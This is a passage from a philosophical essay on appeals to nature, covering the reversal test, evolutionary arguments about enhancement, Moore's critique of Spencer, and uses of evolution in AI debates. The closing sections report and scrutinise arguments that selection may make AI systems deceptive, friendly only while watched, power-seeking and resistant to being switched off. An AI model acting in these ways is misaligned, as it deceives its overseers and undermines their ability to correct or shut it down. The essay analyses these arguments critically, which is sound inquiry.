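Most of the problems that worried the critic also occur in the story. Schools would have to adjust to smarter children whether a therapy or cleaner water had raised their intelligence. Someone who thinks acting is morally different from allowing can still distinguish the cases, but that objection is not about consequences.

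One difference does concern consequences. By the time the water clears, people have lived with the therapy for years and would know about any side effects that are slow to appear, whereas a population with clean water would be taking it for the first time. Bostrom and Ord can ignore this difference because they stipulate that the therapy is safe, but for a real drug it could matter more than anything else in the thought experiment.

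### What the tests leave open

Both tests are about consequences, so they don't settle whether parents have a right to choose their children's genes, or whether doing so wrongs the child. Bostrom and Ord wrote only that "one might speculate" that people's preference for natural things comes partly from status quo bias.

The preference for the natural can't come entirely from status quo bias, because it often conflicts with the preference for what already exists. An organic farmer who wants to abolish pesticides prefers the natural option to the existing one. Most of the people in Rozin's survey who preferred the plant vitamin to the identical synthetic one were choosing between two products that already exist. In the enhancement debate, though, the two preferences coincide, since our unenhanced abilities are both what we have now and what we have without intervening. It is therefore hard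 to tell which preference motivates a particular critic.

Some opponents of change pass the reversal test. If everyone became four inches taller, clothes, vehicles and doorways would no longer fit, and Bostrom and Ord see no obvious benefit to make up for it. It is no coincidence that people's present height is good for them, because they have built their surroundings around it. The same could be true of other traits, and a critic who can name the things that depend on a trait's present value passes the test.

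Equality provides another real optimum. If a person's welfare is exactly average for the society, making that person better or worse off increases inequality, so the present level is best for equality. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge this exception but think the test still applies to people who are already privileged. Someone who opposes enhancing only the rich should say whether it would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage.

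Sandel may pass the reversal test for a different reason. Bostrom and Ord read him as holding that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so he can agree that less would be better. He doesn't claim that the present amount is ideal, and this clears him of the suspicion of status quo bias. It doesn't show that he is right, though, and his view commits him to criticizing some things that parents do now.

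Clarke argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they need to clarify the burden of proof it imposes. A critic can't reasonably be expected to prove that human intelligence is at its best possible level, because nobody could prove this about anything so complicated. If a plausible reason is enough, the burden is fair but easier to meet.

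### Is it irrational to prefer what exists?

Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that a bias toward the status quo is sometimes rational. The argument relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Even if the new children are just as good, Job has reason to wish he had kept the first ones.

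The principle gives a critic of enhancement a reason to oppose both raising and lowering intelligence, because either change might destroy parts of our existing way of life. Nebel considers this only a partial defence of the critic's position, since the reasons for raising intelligence may be stronger.

The poisoned water case suggests that Cohen's principle gives only weak reasons to keep things as they are. By the time the chemical disappears, people have a valuable way of life at intelligence level L, and letting their intelligence rise would disrupt it. The principle therefore gives them some reason to keep poisoning themselves, but hardly anyone would think it a strong one.

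Cohen's principle also gives little support to the appeal to nature. It protects things because they exist and are valuable, so it covers a cathedral or a university as well as a forest, but not smallpox.

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objects to the whole debate because both supporters and opponents of enhancement engage in speculative ethics. They start with "if this technology were possible" and then argue as though it were on its way. According to the blog post *Against nanoethics*, he considers ethical concern "a scarce resource" that we should direct toward developments that are actually happening.

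The reversal test's conclusion holds only if the method is safe and affordable, so it gives nobody a reason to take a drug that hasn't met those conditions. But the reasoning doesn't depend on future technology. Bostrom and Ord also apply it to the influence parents already have through embryo screening, nutrition in pregnancy and the timing of births.

Nordmann also compares Bostrom and Ord's shifting of the burden of proof to the tactics of creationists, who demand equal standing for their theory because biologists can't prove evolution absolutely. Clarke answers that creationists are evading overwhelming evidence, and that no comparable evidence supports opposition to cognitive enhancement.

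### Why we haven't already evolved that way

The reversal test assumes that an enhancement is safe, but much of the suspicion of unnatural interventions is about their safety. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) think this suspicion contains "a grain of truth". The human body is extremely complicated and doctors often fail even to repair it, so a claim to have improved a healthy one deserves some doubt. They call this doubt the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved that way?

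They describe three kinds of good answer:

- **Changed tradeoffs.** Our circumstances are different from those of our ancestors. A craving for sugar was useful when food was scarce, and it is harmful now that sweets are everywhere. Reducing the craving could therefore be an improvement today even though it would have been a disadvantage then.
- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Natural selection can't produce every useful trait. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a dangerous anemia. It would be best for everyone in a malarial region to have exactly one, but when both parents have one copy, each child has a 25% chance of inheriting two. Genetic screening could achieve what natural selection can't.
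- **Value discordance.** Natural selection favours inclusive fitness, which is roughly success in passing on one's genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. That is different from a good life. Contraception lowers fitness, and many people are glad to have it.

Fitness and welfare differ widely. We quickly get used to good fortune and start wanting more, which may have kept our ancestors from becoming complacent but makes lasting contentment difficult. Jealousy, anxiety and despair may also have helped people survive and reproduce, as may a capacity for cruelty, which is bad for everyone else. A drug that made people more compassionate might have reduced an ancestor's fitness by making them less able to threaten revenge or more likely to spare an enemy, but those same effects might make the drug good for society.

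*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an update of the earlier paper, applies the question to a pill that seems to improve long-term memory. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. If the pill works by making the brain use more energy, one answer is that the tradeoffs have changed, because our ancestors could not have found enough extra food and we can.

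Suppose instead that the pill uses no extra energy and imitates a substance the body could easily have produced. Neither changed tradeoffs nor evolutionary restrictions seems to explain why we don't have better memories. The remaining explanation is value discordance, since people value memory for reasons unrelated to reproduction, but that alone doesn't justify taking the pill. If our ancestors could have evolved better memories and didn't, better memories would probably have reduced their fitness, and anyone thinking of taking the pill should want to know how.

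An enhancement might have an unpleasant side effect. Scientists engineered a strain of mice, nicknamed "Doogie", to have better memories, and the mice also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Someone who knew about this kind of side effect could decide whether the better memory was worth it. If nobody can suggest what the side effect might be, Bostrom and colleagues advise great caution, because it could be an illness that appears only years later. They accept that a long record of successful use, or good evidence from animals, can outweigh this concern.

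This reasoning applies whether or not the pill is natural. A herbal extract that promised the same improvement would raise the same question, so the reasoning gives a shopper no grounds for trusting the herb over the pill. A working body that natural selection has shaped over a long time deserves some trust, but only to the extent that its design serves our own purposes in our present circumstances.

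Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the evolutionary optimality challenge exaggerates how well evolution has designed us. Bostrom and colleagues answer that this exaggeration makes the challenge too strict, so we can be more confident in an enhancement that passes anyway. The challenge will also wrongly flag some enhancements that would have been fine.

The answer doesn't cover the error of accepting a plausible but false evolutionary story. It's easy to invent a reason why some trait would have been a disadvantage on the African savannah, and hard to check it, so an imaginative enthusiast could make almost any enhancement pass the challenge. Bostrom and colleagues don't offer the challenge as a replacement for clinical trials, and a trial that finds harm should count for more than any such story.

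## Appeals to evolution about human values and artificial minds

The evolutionary optimality challenge uses natural selection as evidence about whether a change to the body is likely to work. Some people have gone much further and treated evolution as a guide to what is good. When Moore wrote *Principia Ethica*, the best known of them was the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer. Similar arguments now appear in debates about artificial intelligence.

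### Moore's criticism of Spencer

Spencer thought that human conduct gained "ethical sanction" as it evolved away from war and toward industry and cooperation. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore objected that Spencer had spent two chapters arguing only that cooperative conduct is more evolved, and then claimed to have shown that it is better. The missing step is easy to overlook because most people already approve of cooperation. Moore suspected Spencer of treating "better" as if it meant "more evolved", which would be the naturalistic fallacy, but admitted that Spencer wrote too loosely for anyone to be sure.

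Darwin's theory can't show that what survives is better. Moore pointed out that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of those "fittest to survive", though it sounds like praise. If the earth gradually cooled, a species that we consider far lower than ourselves might outlive us, and the theory would explain that equally well. People had also supposed that "higher" races tend to outlive "lower" ones, such as Native Americans, to which Moore responded, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

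He also denied that progress is a law of nature. Natural selection is a law because it describes what will always happen under given conditions. But human beings developed from simpler animals once, because the conditions happened to be right, and under other conditions the same law would lead to our extinction.

Elsewhere, Spencer said that more evolved conduct is better only if life is pleasant on the whole. This supplies a premise about value, but it makes pleasure the standard instead of evolution. It also doesn't prove Spencer's intended conclusion that more life is better as long as life is pleasant. Moore replied that if only pleasure matters, a small amount of intensely happy life could be better than a huge amount of life that is barely worth living.

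Moore accepted that some ways of connecting evolution with ethics involve no fallacy. Someone can believe that evolution has been progress on the whole, but that is already a value judgment. It also doesn't mean that every product of evolution is an improvement, so we would still have to evaluate each one. Someone can also treat being more evolved as a sign of being better, which Moore took to be Spencer's main view. But we would have to know what is better before we could check whether the sign is reliable, and then we would hardly need it.

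Moore thought evolutionary theory was most useful to ethics as a way to learn what we can achieve and how. For example, a doctor who knows how bacteria evolve resistance will prescribe antibiotics more carefully, but the doctor's reason for siding with the patient doesn't come from evolutionary theory.

### Evolution as the definition of human values

The alignment problem is how to make AI systems act on the right values. Many researchers want these systems to learn human values, which requires defining what human values are. In 2004, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested, roughly, that they are what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody knows how to work out what people would want under those conditions, or whether they would agree.

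A more recent proposal defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that evolution gave us, such as a liking for parks and warm weather, and a sense of fairness. AI systems would learn these preferences in detail by doing research in evolutionary psychology, which studies how natural selection shaped behaviour. The proposal's author admits that the field is immature, and that its hypotheses are easier to invent than to test, but thinks it gives researchers a definite target. The target doesn't have to rank every possible future. Killing everyone clearly violates our evolved intuitions, but those intuitions don't settle how to balance individual freedom against social cohesion.

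An argument that uses evolution only to describe what people want isn't an appeal to nature. It needs the premise that AI systems should serve what people want, but a developer who relied on opinion polls would need the same premise. We can find out whether the argument also treats preferences as good because they evolved by looking at cases where an evolved preference conflicts with something else people care about.

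Sugar is one such case. People evolved to crave it, but many also want to avoid diabetes. Here the proposal relies on what people would want on reflection, which is close to Yudkowsky's answer. The justification is partly that reflecting on our instincts, and sometimes overriding them, is itself an evolved ability. But the craving evolved too, so evolution can't be the reason to prefer reflection over the craving.

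Critics of the proposal object that evolved human values also include ambition and a desire for dominance, and that copying these into a powerful AI system would be dangerous. This partly misunderstands the proposal, since the system would serve people's interests without acquiring their drives. But some people want power over others, and a system that serves people has to handle that desire somehow. The proposal relies on our evolved sense of fairness to restrain it. That is sensible, but evolution produced both fairness and ambition, so favoring fairness requires the separate evaluation that Moore described.

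The same writer makes a stronger claim in *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, an essay in an online series about AI. The essay argues that because chemistry contains no goals and psychology is full of them, "ought" must originate somewhere in between, in biology, where organisms evolved to pursue survival and reproduction. This reasonably explains how creatures with goals came to exist, but it doesn't show which goals are worth pursuing.

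The essay explicitly sets that question aside. It uses "ought" the way an engineer does when saying that a bridge ought to have stronger beams, meaning that it might otherwise collapse in a high wind. This avoids Hume's gap, since the engineer already wants the bridge to stay up. But the essay also claims that the purpose of an artificial agent is to maximize its creators' evolutionary fitness. That makes evolution the authority, and few people would accept the results, since an AI system with this purpose would have a reason to discourage contraception.

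### Evolution as a reason for doubt

Other philosophers make evolutionary debunking arguments, which claim that a moral belief deserves less trust because evolution would have produced it whether or not it was true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

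The argument combines a causal premise, that natural selection strongly influenced some of our values, with an epistemic premise, that natural selection doesn't track moral truth. Some philosophers use it against particular values, such as retribution or favouring our own species, while others use it against all of morality.

Dale and Saad think that these debunking arguments affect which values we should give to AI systems, even though philosophers disagree about whether the arguments work. Developers might use the arguments to filter out values that they discredit. The arguments might also change whose preferences count. Suppose that people are biased against digital minds only because our ancestors never could cooperate with any. If developers excluded digital minds' preferences because of this bias, a debunking argument could undermine the exclusion.

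If the argument discredits all our values, developers have no basis for choosing an AI system's values. Telling the system to follow the correct moral theory, whatever it is, doesn't avoid the problem, because the decision to give that instruction also depends on a value judgment.

An AI system that evaluated debunking arguments for itself could also go wrong. If it learned to reject favouritism toward our own species as a product of tribal instincts, it might reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. Dale and Saad therefore want AI systems to err toward changing their values too little in response to such arguments, since a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous and even a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous system safe.

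People who base values on evolution and people who use evolution to debunk those values both need a premise that links a value's origin to its worth. The first group must assume that AI systems should serve the values evolution gave us. The second must assume that a belief deserves less trust if the process that produced it doesn't track the truth. The second premise is much easier to accept, because it applies equally to beliefs produced by a pill or a horoscope and doesn't treat a natural origin as special.

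The argument also assumes that natural selection doesn't track moral truth, and whether that is so depends on what moral truth is. Human attitudes determine the rules of etiquette, so it makes no sense to worry that evolution misled us about them. If moral facts depend on our attitudes in a similar way, evolution may give us less reason to doubt our values. Dale and Saad answer that some beliefs would still be open to doubt. Suppose that moral facts are whatever fully informed people would agree on after reflection. Someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong might learn that, because of how the belief evolved, people would give it up after such reflection.

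Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that a value is mistaken. Concluding that loyalty to family is wrong because it evolved is no better than concluding that it is right for the same reason. A belief may also have other support. Natural selection would have made us hate pain whether or not pain is bad, but the experience of a toothache gives us a further reason to think that pain is bad.

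### AI as the next stage of evolution

Some people welcome the prospect that AI will replace human beings as the most powerful minds on earth. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a method by which machines learn from rewards, gave an argument in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organization can impose a single view of how to run the world.
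2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable. This is a prediction, and someone who dreads the outcome could accept every step of his argument. The first and last steps are the most doubtful. Governments can restrict one technology without agreeing about everything, and the most intelligent people don't usually run countries.

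Sutton then encouraged people to feel positively about succession. He described the universe's history as a series of great stages, from dust to stars and planets, then to life, and now to beings that other beings design. "I think we should be proud," he said. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) predicts and endorses this step in the same sentence, writing that AI can be seen as the universe's next big step, and an inevitable one, "in which case it should be embraced".

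The words "in which case" skip the bridge premise. Moore had criticized people who presume that the side on which nature is working is the right side, and the next step in the development of the universe could be a bad one. Inevitability wouldn't make that step good either. Opposing an inevitable outcome may be pointless, but so is opposing the fact that we die, and most people don't embrace death. Sutton also told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, so even if it is inevitable, people can still try to influence how it turns out. That remark is hard to reconcile with his earlier description of AI as an "unalloyed good" in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

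Some of Sutton's other reasons don't appeal to nature. He thinks that understanding intelligence would be a great achievement, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make change attractive. Patel answered that the kind of change matters. A Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have had good reason to ask what the Bolsheviks were planning. This disagreement is about which future would be better, and the history of the stars is irrelevant to it.

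Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to speed up technological progress. Its best-known advocate is Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Based Beff Jezos. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes his boast that the movement is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". His manifesto for the movement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, advises people to follow the "will of the universe", by which he means a tendency in physics toward larger and smarter civilizations that extract more free energy (energy available to do work). He adds that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life.

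Even if physics favours such civilizations, as the manifesto predicts, that is no reason to help them. A wildfire also releases a great deal of free energy, but that doesn't justify letting it burn. The manifesto does say that civilizations will convert the energy into "utility". If that means happiness or some other benefit, it gives a reason to help them, but then the case for faster progress depends on whether progress would produce that benefit, not on the will of the universe.

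### Minds that did not evolve

Other people make the opposite appeal and deny moral status to minds that humans build. A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake. A rock has none, so smashing one can wrong its owner but not the rock.

*2.5. Evolution and Ethics* distinguishes between evolved minds and well-designed AI systems when assigning moral status. It argues that an evolved creature will care about its own survival and its relatives, so if it is intelligent enough, we should probably grant it moral status where we can. A well-designed AI system would care about its own welfare only as a means of helping its creators. It wouldn't want moral status, and the essay concludes that we shouldn't grant it any. The case for granting moral status also covers a human mind copied onto a computer, because its motives evolved, so it doesn't matter whether a mind runs on carbon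 or silicon.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) propose the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, which holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence. They point out that we already accept this about people. Children conceived through in vitro fertilization don't have lower status, and even opponents of human cloning generally agree that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby.

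Origin can still matter indirectly. If a procedure during pregnancy caused a fetus to develop without a brain, that would affect the child's moral status. But a child who lacked a brain for natural reasons would have the same status.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a selfless AI system and a human don't have the same functionality, so the principle doesn't imply that they have the same status. The argument for treating them differently is mainly about what they want, and origin matters as evidence of that. If engineers built a mind exactly like a human one, with the same fears and capacity for pain, anyone who denied it moral status because it hadn't evolved would be treating origin as important in itself. That would be an appeal to nature, and they would have to explain why a cloned baby is different. The writer who defends the distinction doesn't go that far,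 and cautiously supports moral consideration for some AI systems of about human ability if they have humanlike motives.

It's also doubtful that a being lacks moral status because it doesn't want any. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that it is wrong to hurt a mouse without a strong reason, even though mice don't ask for moral status. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Boudry (2025) recalls a talking cow in a Douglas Adams novel that was bred to want to be eaten and recommends parts of its body to diners. The cow's consent may answer one objection to killing it, but if it can feel pain, hurting it for fun would still be wrong.

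A more practical worry is that giving rights to powerful AI systems with bad values could be disastrous. That may be a good reason not to build them, but it doesn't show that they would lack moral status, since dangerous people have it too. Bostrom argues in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* that we shouldn't create beings we expect to harm existing people, but that once a being exists, we should take its interests into account.

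None of this shows that any AI system is conscious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle would apply only if an artificial mind had the same experiences as a natural one.

### Predictions from natural selection

Evolution can also be evidence about how AI systems will behave. In a 2023 paper, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection favours AIs over humans. As Boudry explains, natural selection requires only that things vary, pass on their traits, and have traits that affect which of them survive and reproduce. AI systems already meet these conditions. They differ from one another, new versions inherit features from old ones, and the market eliminates the less successful. Hendrycks predicts that companies and governments will hand more decisions to whichever systems help them beat their rivals, and that those systems will tend to be deceptive and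 seek power.

Hendrycks's argument isn't an appeal to nature, because he doesn't claim that a trait is good if selection favours it. He and Sutton both expect power to pass to AI systems, but Hendrycks considers this a danger and Sutton is proud of it.

Boudry, who wrote a reply to Hendrycks with the philosopher Simon Friederich, accepts that AI systems undergo selection but denies that this will make them selfish, arguing that only blind selection tends to do that. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but most are friendly because breeders chose friendly ones. People still decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they mostly want cooperative ones. Fierce competition between companies doesn't have to make their products aggressive, either. Airlines compete, and flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety.

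The comparison with airlines is weaker than it looks. Everyone can tell when a plane has crashed, but developers who select for friendly behaviour may get a system that is friendly only while they are watching. Dale and Saad describe a similar risk, that a system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that human breeders "can act only on external and visible characters". He also admits that domestication is imperfect even in animals, since dogs still bite and pigs still resist slaughter.

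The AI pioneer Yann LeCun, whom Boudry quotes, argues that AI systems did not evolve and so had no need to develop a survival instinct, which means their intelligence can serve whatever goals we give them. This is a claim about what causes a survival instinct, though it may sound like an appeal to nature in reverse. It could be wrong, because evolution may not be the only cause. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that a machine can't fetch coffee if it is dead, so a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Boudry thinks that talk of AI "goals" is misleading, and doubts that intelligence must come with a drive for self-preservation.

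Boudry's reassurance about selection depends on people staying in control of which systems survive and reproduce. He agrees with Hendrycks that if superintelligent systems competed in a truly Darwinian environment, they might well evolve a desire for dominance and resist anyone who tried to unplug them.
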